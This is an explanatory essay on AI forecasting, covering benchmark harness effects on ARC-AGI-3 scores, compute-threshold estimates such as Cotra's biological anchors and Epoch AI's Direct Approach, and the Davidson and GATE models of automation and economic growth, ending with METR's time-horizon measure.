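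### The software around the model

A model needs a harness, software that shows it the current state of the game and carries out its actions. The harness also determines what information the model keeps. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted version preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

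In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the standard setup for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark after GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the poor result to the loss of the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Since September, ARC Prize has reported scores both with and without company-specific settings.

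GPT-6 Astra's results support OpenAI's point about memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard setup. The article also corrects a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different setups. In the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

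The standard score is better for comparing companies, but the adapted score is a better guide to what a customer can get from the model, because customers can use the same memory features.

A high score is weaker evidence of generalisation when the harness was built for the test itself. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. The team reported 99% on the public games in July, without changing the models. But the public games are easier, and anyone can study them while designing a harness. In the foundation's own experiments, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. The people who wrote the harness had supplied some of the insight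 that the test should measure.

### Cost and reliability

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it played each of the 55 games in the set once. The foundation paid its human testers $115–140 per session, which covered nine games on average, plus $5 for each game they solved. A human attempt therefore cost at most about $21. ARC Prize also calculates the value of the energy a player's brain uses, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game, but the relevant cost to employers is wages. If the cost of Astra's performance falls 5x to 10x a year, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found for other benchmarks, it will match the human cost in one to two years.

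AI can already solve most ARC-AGI-2 tasks cheaply. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a compute budget of $50 per competition entry for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with a score of 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24%.

Even a perfect score on 55 games leaves some doubt about reliability. A model that fails 5% of such games would still have about a 6% chance of winning all 55. With the same failure rate at each step, a 20-step job would go entirely right only 36% of the time. Astra's failure rate on these games is probably lower, since it scored above 98% at several levels of reasoning effort. Its reliability at other work is much less certain, because real jobs rarely have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

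### What the designers concluded

ARC Prize accepts that Astra passed ARC-AGI-3 and calls the result a major milestone, but not AGI. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and points out that the games are far simpler and less open-ended than the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus largely agrees. He welcomes the model's use of explicit symbolic rules to represent the games, but says it is unknown how robust that ability is and expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

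The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. Replacing each test once AI passes it is consistent with the foundation's definition of AGI, though it may look like moving the goalposts. If AGI can learn whatever humans can, then a system that fails at something ordinary people learn easily isn't AGI. Passing the tests can't confirm that a system is AGI, because they leave other things that humans can learn untested.

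An AI system must therefore pass ARC-AGI-3 to count as AGI under the foundation's definition, but it can have economic value without passing. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the games, but it was already among the models attempting paid freelance projects, and the best of those models produced acceptable work on about a sixth of the projects. Passing was also not sufficient for employee-level work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup but did not meet Epoch's standard on any task.

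## Estimating the compute a stage requires, and how past estimates fared

T, the effective compute that a stage requires, is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Forecasters have records of spending and chip performance, but no record of a training run that produced transformative AI. They have often started from the human brain instead, because it is the only system known to have general intelligence.

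### From running a brain to training one

Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted when AGI would arrive by comparing the speed of computers with the number of operations the brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, expected it in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this record surprisingly good compared with what most people at the time would have predicted. That is generous, since 2010 is the only one of these dates to have passed, and AGI did not arrive by then.

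These forecasts estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train one. She worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and her "anchors" are biological quantities from which an estimate can start. The three anchors she trusted most use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, or how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. K × P^α is the number of stretches of this length that training requires, which grows with the number of parameters P.

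The horizon H is about a second when a model learns to predict the next word, because feedback is immediate, but useful feedback on running a company may take years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible, so she split it into short, medium and long ranges.

She set F at 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs. At that value, a network of the kind common in 2020 would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. With a horizon of about nine hours, the middle of the medium range, her median requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which implies about 10^14 stretches of experience.

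| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's operations from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, feedback after about 30 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's speed, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
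| Evolution | Operations of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None is enough | | Higher | 10% |

Epoch AI's guide to the draft swaps the weights of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors. The weights above fit Cotra's statement that the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together received 25% of the weight.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP/s over a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra added three orders of magnitude, partly because AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. She then reduced the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, reasoning that some company would probably have built transformative AI already if it were so cheap. This raised the median to 10^28.

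For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, and that each had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

The genome anchor assumes that training must find only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Cotra doubted this because the mouse genome is about the same size. If genome size determined the cost, about $2 million of compute would have been enough to train a model with a small fraction of a mouse's brainpower to learn new video games. Researchers had tried to build such models without success.

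If we add up the weights, starting with the anchor that requires the least compute, the total passes 50% in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. The median requirement is therefore close to 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods.

### How the median near 2050 followed

According to Epoch AI's guide, Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and spending on the largest run to double every two years after 2025. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two to three years. These rates are about 1.32x, 1.41x and 1.3x a year. Multiplied together, they give 2.4x a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, 11.5 orders of magnitude below the median requirement. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, closing that gap takes 30 years.

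In Cotra's full model, spending grows faster before 2025 but can't exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP, and gains in price and efficiency level off. These differences from the simpler model roughly offset one another, so the median is similar, at 2052. She rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The full model gives an 8% probability before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

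Strictly, these are probabilities that someone could afford the training run. Cotra thought they were too high for early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers would probably find other routes.

### An estimate without the brain

The Epoch AI forecast of 2023 derives T from a scaling law, using a method called the Direct Approach. Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a scientist or a model wrote it. The better the model predicts human text, the less evidence each token provides. For an ideal judge, the average evidence per token equals the model's loss minus E, the lowest loss any model could reach. So:

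tokens a human judge needs = slowdown × ln(odds) / (loss − E)

The odds express how sure the judge wants to be, and the slowdown is how many times more text a human needs than an ideal judge. Once a forecaster chooses the length of text that should fool a judge, the formula gives the required loss, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach it.

Epoch AI's median slowdown is 53, and the middle of its range for text length is about 21,000 tokens, or roughly four scientific papers. With these values, if the judge wants odds of ten to one, the model's loss must be within 0.006 of the minimum. Under Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law, the least compute needed to reach that loss is about 10^34 FLOP.

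This is close to Cotra's median, but the agreement means little because the result is extremely sensitive to the length chosen. With these values, compute rises with roughly the 6.5th power of length, so doubling the length multiplies compute by about 90. Epoch AI's 80% range for length, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, translates to a range of 13 orders of magnitude in compute, the same as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Both the length range and the slowdown come from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, and Epoch AI calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input.

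Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI then lowered the requirement. It counted the orders of magnitude between 10^25 FLOP and the upper bound and kept five-sevenths of them, which lowers a bound of 10^34 FLOP to about 3 × 10^31. At 2023 growth rates, this judgement alone can move a forecast date by several years.

### Scoring Cotra's inputs

Scott Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with later data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026).

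| Input | Cotra's report | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | | Close |
| FLOP per dollar | | Close |
| Length of training runs | Not modeled | Runs grew longer |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x a year | 3.0x a year |
| Threshold | About 3 × 10^34 FLOP | Unknown |

According to the data, effective compute grew 10.7x a year in total, with physical compute growing 3.6x. Alexander also gives 3.6x as the total growth Cotra expected, which may be a mistake, since her long-run rates multiply to only 2.4x.

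The spending estimate has been accurate so far, but that may not last. It assumes that spending doubles every two years from 2025, which is growth of 1.41x a year, while the big cloud companies' capital spending has been growing about 1.7x a year.

The largest single error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra started mainly from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative model because researchers can't optimise directly for a model that doesn't exist yet, as they can for a benchmark like AlexNet's. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Alexander thinks the AlexNet rate was too low, because matching an old model is an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements.

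The 3.0x figure is disputed, and Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms alone is about the same as Cotra's. But a forecast of effective compute should also include gains from better data, so Cotra's estimate was still too low if 3.0x is right.

The simple formula shows how much each error matters. The table holds the threshold at 3 × 10^34 FLOP and starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Rates used | Growth a year | Threshold reached |
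|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4x | 2050 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 5.6x | 2035 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7x | 2037 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 2031 |

Correcting algorithmic progress moves the date by 15 of the 19 years if it is corrected first, but by only 6 if it is corrected after physical compute, because growth is already faster by then. On a logarithmic scale, where the order doesn't matter, algorithmic progress accounts for 56% of the error in the growth rate. Alexander is right that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast much closer, but correcting physical compute alone would have done nearly as much.

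Alexander also reports John Crox's recalculation of a model by Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's approach to let AI speed up AI research. He credits Epoch AI's faster growth rates with moving the model's date from 2040 to 2030, but the recalculation also lowered the threshold. Faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034, a little over half of the shift. The rest came from cutting the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That cut relied on a guess that 2024 models could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and on an estimate of the FLOP gap, the extra effective compute between partial and full automation.

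### Whether the anchors carried any information

Alexander considers the anchors a success. He thinks they fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still has to go. Using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. He concedes that the anchors' success may have been luck.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he distrusted the anchors and expected new kinds of AI that no trend in algorithmic progress would capture. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. By early 2026 Alexander saw no such paradigm shift. Reasoning models came closest to one, but their tenfold saving in compute equals only about one year of progress at 10.7x growth. Alexander still thought Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting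 AI before 2050 had held up.

Accurate predictions of compute growth don't show that the anchors are right, because that part of the forecast doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. Averaging the anchors helps only if each one contains some information about T. The lifetime and evolution anchors may offset each other only because one is very low and the other very high.

A forecast of about 2030 is also a weak test of the threshold. With growth of 10.7x a year from 2020, a threshold of 10^31 gives 2028 and one of 10^36 gives 2033. Anyone who had picked a threshold in that range without considering biology would now look about as accurate as Cotra. The 2030 date is itself only what other forecasters currently expect.

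David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, found a more specific problem. Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI was than the brain in 2020 using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But T is supposed to be measured in 2020 methods, and 20 years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year amounts to more than nine orders of magnitude. She also compared AI models with animals whose brains perform a similar amount of computation. That comparison does depend on the year, so the objection weakens her adjustment but leaves it some support.

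Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits, as he explains in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argues that Yudkowsky mostly attacks assumptions the report doesn't make about how transformative AI will be developed. The evolution anchor still provides some bound. Cotra gave a 90% probability that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, and growth of 10.7x a year would reach that around 2037. But physical compute probably can't grow that fast for so long, and the bound depends on the assumption that developers can do at least as well as evolution.

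It is hard to tell which anchors existing models have passed, because the rate of algorithmic progress is disputed. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year from 2020, matching Grok-3 with 2020 methods would have taken about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, just past the median of the lifetime anchor. At 10x a year, it would have taken 10^31 FLOP, the median of the short-horizon anchor.

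The length of tasks AI can do doesn't show what the horizon is either. Cotra's horizon is the time it takes for training to give useful feedback, which can be much shorter than the tasks the model learns to do. If predicting text one token at a time teaches skills that carry over to long tasks, the effective horizon stays short. Alexander rules out a horizon of seconds because AI could already do tasks that take people hours and AGI had not arrived. But success at those tasks could support the short-horizon anchor, although labs now also train models directly on longer tasks.

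### Why threshold errors last longer

Forecasters can correct growth rates every year as new data come in. By 2022, with two more years of data than Cotra, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had argued that algorithms were improving faster than she assumed. He also thought her forecast was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and compute prices instead of ranges.

Forecasters can't use yearly data to correct T in the same way. Two forecasters who put it at 10^31 and 10^36 can agree on every chip sale and training run. Their predictions differ only once effective compute passes 10^31, when the first expects transformative AI and the second doesn't. Even then, it may be unclear for a while who was right, because Cotra defined a transformative model by the effect that running many copies would have, and companies may take years to deploy them. If transformative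 AI doesn't arrive, the first forecaster can also raise T and keep the method.

Forecasters can find an error sooner if they measure partial progress. The AI Futures Project now sets its threshold by extrapolating results on coding tasks, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Forecasters can check that extrapolation against new models every few months, but they still have to decide what result would mean that AI can replace a lab's programmers.

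## From effective compute to automated tasks and output

A threshold for full automation leaves out what happens before AI reaches it. AI that could do a third of all paid tasks might already raise output a great deal, and it would presumably take less compute to train than AI that could do them all. To forecast this period, researchers have to estimate how the share of tasks AI can do rises with effective compute, and how output responds.

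### Davidson's takeoff model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson examined how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably reorganise their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. Workers earn about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year.

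Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, a factor called the FLOP gap. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible, because the evidence is indirect.

GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Data on human brains suggest a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with about 5 more IQ points, which extrapolates to 120 more points for a brain ten times larger. Davidson thought that would be enough to cross the gap, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute. He admits that this extrapolation is heroic.

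Reorganising a job around partial automation is also difficult, so AI that firms find worth using for 20% of tasks may be close to doing everything. This again suggests a small gap. But if the hardest tasks require training with feedback that takes months, the gap could exceed five orders of magnitude.

Davidson then estimated how long AI would take to cross the gap.

| Method | Years from 20% to 100% |
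|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI speeding up research and growth | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 |

The simple calculation divides four orders of magnitude by growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which gives eight years. The full model adds delays and bottlenecks, which lengthen the estimated time. It also lets partly capable AI speed up research, which shortens it. The simulations draw each input from a range, and the middle 80% of their results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

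A wider gap takes longer to cross but can make full automation arrive earlier. If T stays the same, a wider gap means that AI can do 20% of tasks at a lower level of compute, so it starts to speed up research sooner.

### How updated inputs moved the dates

The simulations gave a median date of 2043 for full automation of cognitive tasks, assuming a median training requirement of about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods. When Davidson reran them with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved to late 2033 and the median crossing time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

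John Crox used the FLOP gap in reverse to lower T in the recalculation that gave a date of 2030. Davidson started from an estimate of T and subtracted the gap to find where substantial automation begins. Crox started from the guess that 2024 models, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Under Davidson's assumptions, 1% automation is six orders of magnitude below full automation, and 2.5% is a little over five below. Scaling 10^27 up by that last amount gives a T of 2 × 10^32.

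Forecasters can revise such an estimate as models improve, but any error in the estimated gap carries over to T. If the true gap is two orders of magnitude larger than estimated, the true T is 100 times higher.

### How GATE turns spending into compute

In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, and spending on AI then grows at rates he chose. *GATE* instead calculates how much it would be worth spending. An imaginary planner runs the world economy and divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides compute between training and inference. A computer starts with a guess at the plan for every year and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the value of people's consumption over time.

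The model has three modules, for compute, automation and production. In the compute module, research improves hardware and software according to this equation:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The constant θ scales the equation to match current growth. The exponent λ determines how much extra spending speeds up progress, and φ determines how much harder progress gets as efficiency rises. With the default values for software, doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only 10%, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by 20%. Software efficiency starts out growing 70% a year. Its growth slows further as it approaches a ceiling, set by default at 10,000 times the 2025 level.

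Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new chips. About 30% of the chip stock wears out each year.

Expanding the stock quickly is expensive. If the planner adds chips equal to a fraction x of the existing stock in one year, the default settings multiply their cost by:

((2x + 1)^4 − 1) / (8x)

Increasing the existing stock by half costs 3.75 times as much as it would without this penalty, and doubling the stock costs ten times as much. Epoch AI chose such a steep penalty because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers.

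### The automation rule

The automation module turns effective compute into a share of tasks. Let C be the effective compute of the largest training run, f0 the share of tasks already automated at the start, and gap the FLOP gap in orders of magnitude. The share of tasks AI can do is:

- f0, if C is at most T / 10^gap
- f0 + (1 − f0) × (log10 C − log10 T + gap) / gap, if C is between T / 10^gap and T
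- 100%, if C is above T

Suppose T is 10^33, the gap is 5 orders of magnitude and AI can do 5% of tasks at the start. Nothing new becomes automatable until C passes 10^28. A training run of 10^30 covers two of the five orders of magnitude, so AI can do 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4, or 43%, of tasks. Each further order of magnitude adds 19 percentage points. If effective compute grows 15x a year, it crosses the gap in a little over four years.

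*GATE* uses a default T of 10^36.5, a gap of about 5.9 orders of magnitude and a starting share of 10%. It also lets AI work longer on hard tasks, which by default can make up for a training run about 300 times too small. AI trained with 10^34 effective FLOP could therefore do every task, though some would be very expensive to run.

The default T comes from Cotra's work on biological anchors, which measured compute based on 2020 methods, while GATE measures effective compute based on 2025 methods. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, the same requirement would be about 240 times lower in 2025 terms. Leaving out this conversion delays the projected date of full automation by about two years if effective compute grows 15x a year.

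The shape of the curve is also a guess. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) object that nothing in particular justifies it. They describe the curve as a sigmoid (S-shaped), but their objection also applies to the published rule, which is a straight line between two flat parts. Nobody has measured what share of the economy's tasks AI can do at several levels of compute, so forecasters have little data to fit a curve to.

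### Digital workers

GATE expresses the compute spent on running AI as a number of digital workers, each of which does as much of a task as one human worker:

digital workers on a task = inference compute for that task / compute needed to match one worker

The compute needed to match one person rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. The lower figure is based on software that recognises written characters, and the higher one on Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, multiplied by 10 to 100. An H100 at full speed performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. With 2025 software, it could match 30 million people at the easiest task but only a thirtieth of a person at the hardest.

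These are the minimum requirements for AI with enough training for the task. If a task requires ten times as much training compute as the largest run has used, matching one worker takes 100 times as much inference compute. More training therefore makes hard tasks possible and reduces the inference compute they need, but it uses compute that could have run digital workers.

GATE may overestimate how many digital workers a given stock of chips can support, because it counts only arithmetic, while memory often limits how fast chips can run a model. The error might not matter much near full automation. Davidson calculated that by the time a lab could train AI able to do every cognitive task, the world's computing power could run about 10 trillion copies of it. Memory could slow automation more early on, when few chips are available for hard tasks.

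### How bottleneck tasks limit output

The production module first combines all tasks into one quantity, the labour composite:

labour composite = (average of amount^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here "amount" means how much of each task people and digital workers do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. GATE keeps σ below one, so tasks in short supply, called bottleneck tasks, hold back output even if others are plentiful.

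With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the composite is 1 divided by the average of 1/amount across tasks. If there is one unit of every task, the composite is 1. Suppose AI then supplies half of the tasks in unlimited amounts, so 1/amount falls to zero for those tasks. If people can't change jobs, 1/amount stays at 1 for the other half, the average falls to 0.5, and the composite rises to 2. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, people do twice as much of each, the average falls to 0.25, and the composite rises to 4.

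Output grows less than the composite, because production also needs machines and buildings:

output = constant × composite^a × capital^(1 − a)

If the share a is 0.6 and capital stays fixed, quadrupling the composite multiplies output by 2.3, and doubling it multiplies output by 1.5. The table shows results for other values of a.

| Tasks in unlimited supply | Composite, workers move | Composite, workers can't move | Output, workers move | Output, workers can't move |
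|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6x | 1.25x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 50% | 4x | 2x | 2.3x | 1.5x |
| 75% | 16x | 4x | 5.3x | 2.3x |
| 90% | 100x | 10x | 16x | 4x |

Each time AI takes over half of the remaining tasks, output rises by the same factor. Going from 50% to 75% automation therefore raises output by the same proportion as going from zero to 50%, although it automates half as many tasks. If the share of automated tasks rises at a steady pace, growth speeds up as full automation approaches.

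GATE's default elasticity is about 0.61, and a is 0.65. Epoch AI took the elasticity from a review of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy, not how easily one kind of task replaces another. If half of all tasks are in unlimited supply, capital is fixed and workers are free to move, output rises 3.1x at the default elasticity. Across the range of ρ that GATE allows, the increase varies from 1.7x to 15x.

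GATE applies one elasticity to every pair of tasks, but Benzell and Fradkin question whether a single value can describe them all. Fradkin gives the example of their podcast's transcripts, which software now produces almost unaided. Without the software, the podcast would probably have no transcripts, so automating that task hardly raises their productivity. Washing hair before a haircut, by contrast, is a necessary step in the service.

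### What GATE predicts

The *GATE* launch post reports that while AI is automating the economy, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. It also reports that even with modest returns to research, the world acquires enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, describe its default results in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They were surprised by how early growth accelerates. Once AI can do 30% of tasks, world output may grow more than 20% a year. Growth above 30% a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, requires automating about 50–70% of tasks.

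The production equation makes this less surprising. With the default settings, fixed capital and an unlimited supply of automated tasks, raising the automated share from 30% to 37.5% within a year is enough for 20% growth. Under the automation rule, that takes only about a threefold increase in effective compute, which has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. The result therefore depends less on unusually fast progress in AI than on the assumption that the economy automates each task as soon as AI can do it.

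In the default simulation, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. Benzell points out that growth that fast would require productivity to rise sharply in nearly every line of work, including mining ore by hand.

The default plan also includes $25 trillion of spending on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would take over much of their work after full automation, so reaching full automation even a year earlier is worth a very large investment.

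GATE has three add-ons that make its predictions more cautious. An R&D wedge reduces the returns to research, because companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. An uncertainty setting makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The third stops workers from moving between tasks. With all three switched on, Potlogea and Ho still found 12% growth when AI could do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth around full automation.

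The wedge barely changed investment in the first year. Adding a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks reduced that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above actual spending.

### Which assumptions bring the dates forward

In the default version, the planner knows how much compute every task will take and invests years before the returns arrive, which brings the predicted dates forward. Real investors lack this foresight, and they compete for the profits. Trying to beat rivals could make labs invest more than a planner would, but actual spending has been far below the planner's.

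The uncertainty add-on removes only part of this foresight. The planner considers several automation curves that match up to a point, after which all but one of them level off. The true curve is always the one that reaches 100%. The planner's uncertainty can therefore delay investment, but GATE can't represent a world in which AI can't automate some tasks at any level of compute.

The fixed list of tasks also makes full automation come sooner, because new kinds of work would delay it if people did them better than AI at first. *GATE* also ranks tasks only by complexity and doesn't separate mental from manual work. In the model, a digital worker can replace a nurse or a bricklayer without a robot, so the timeline leaves out the time needed to design robots and build them in large numbers. Davidson's milestones avoid part of this problem by covering only cognitive tasks.

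GATE's treatment of capital also makes growth faster. Even with fixed capital, output rises without limit as the number of digital workers grows. Davidson allowed for a stronger bottleneck, guessing that without additional machines and equipment, unlimited AI able to do all cognitive tasks would raise output about sixfold. In GATE, a 16-fold rise in the labour composite produces the same gain, and adding more digital workers raises output further.

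GATE measures ability by compute alone, which could make its dates too early or too late. It leaves out training data, which may be scarce for tasks that involve physical experiments, and this makes its dates too early. It also ignores limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which may severely restrict training runs somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. But a new method could make previously impossible tasks feasible without saving much compute on others. A single measure of effective compute can't represent such a breakthrough, so GATE might predict some kinds of automation too late.

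The assumption with the most direct effect on economic forecasts is that the planner uses AI for a task as soon as AI can do it, wherever that is economically worthwhile. Firms don't have to redesign jobs, wait for regulators or persuade customers. Output therefore rises sooner, and because higher output funds more chips, later automation also happens sooner. Davidson's model ignores these delays too, but he allowed for them by judgement, making the crossing about 30% longer in general while giving more weight to a sudden jump in ability. He expected AI's effects on the world to lag behind its abilities, unless AI far above human level removed the obstacles itself.

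Several simplifications, by contrast, make growth in GATE slower than it might be. GATE holds productivity constant except where AI supplies labour, so AI never speeds up medicine, materials science or any other research outside computing. Software progress depends on research spending and slows near its ceiling, which largely rules out a feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves its own software. The high default T also slows growth. These choices don't make GATE's early dates more credible, because research into better medicines, for example, would do little to raise output in the first two years.

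### The case for using the model anyway

Epoch AI presents GATE's results as forecasts that depend on the model's assumptions, not as its own view of the future. It advises readers to use the model for general patterns and to treat its numbers as much less reliable. Even the patterns need checking, because the computer sometimes fails to find the best plan. Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly when a result looks strange. If the result then changes a lot, it probably comes from a calculation error.

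*GATE* is also hard to check against real-world data. Since a planner makes all the decisions, the model has no markets and produces no wages, prices or interest rates. Markets respond to expectations, so comparing such predictions with actual market data could have revealed errors years before any change in output.

Potlogea and Ho argue that the model should still change people's minds. They started from a standard growth model, added the engineering of AI, and chose inputs from published evidence and expert opinion. Growth still accelerated in most simulations after they added several of the obstacles that sceptics emphasise. They worry that adding more obstacles until the results looked normal would amount to choosing the answer in advance. In their view, sceptics who give less than a 1% chance to growth above 30% a year by the end of the century are too confident, and so are enthusiasts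 who give it more than 99%.

This is a reasonable case against extreme confidence, but it doesn't support the model's dates. Most of the simulations use the same automation rule, and in all of them AI can eventually do every task, so their agreement can't test either assumption.

Potlogea and Ho also point out that critics criticize GATE from both sides, some for leaving out slow adoption and robots, others for leaving out faster AI research. These errors don't necessarily cancel, because a delay in adoption affects output from the start, while faster research may matter most near full automation.

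GATE's designers are less sure what to make of the investment result. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may see flaws in GATE that the designers have missed. The second explanation deserves at least as much weight, because the same simulation predicts 23% growth in 2027, which the designers reject.

Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* calls GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation that Epoch AI knows of, and lists calibrating it with real-world data as further work. For the automation rule, calibration would mean measuring which tasks AI can do as compute grows, and how much compute it needs to match a worker at each task.

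## Forecasting the automation of AI research in stages

GATE is meant to cover every task in the economy. Some forecasters predict only when AI will take over the work of building AI. That date affects the timing of all later milestones, because algorithmic efficiency could then grow much faster than it has so far. Forecasters also have better data on this work than on most jobs, because researchers can time programmers on set tasks and AI companies can watch their own staff use the models.

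### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it can complete with a stated probability.

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without reliable times, it relies on estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

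chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the agent has an 82% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of finishing a 24-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 1.2 hours, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

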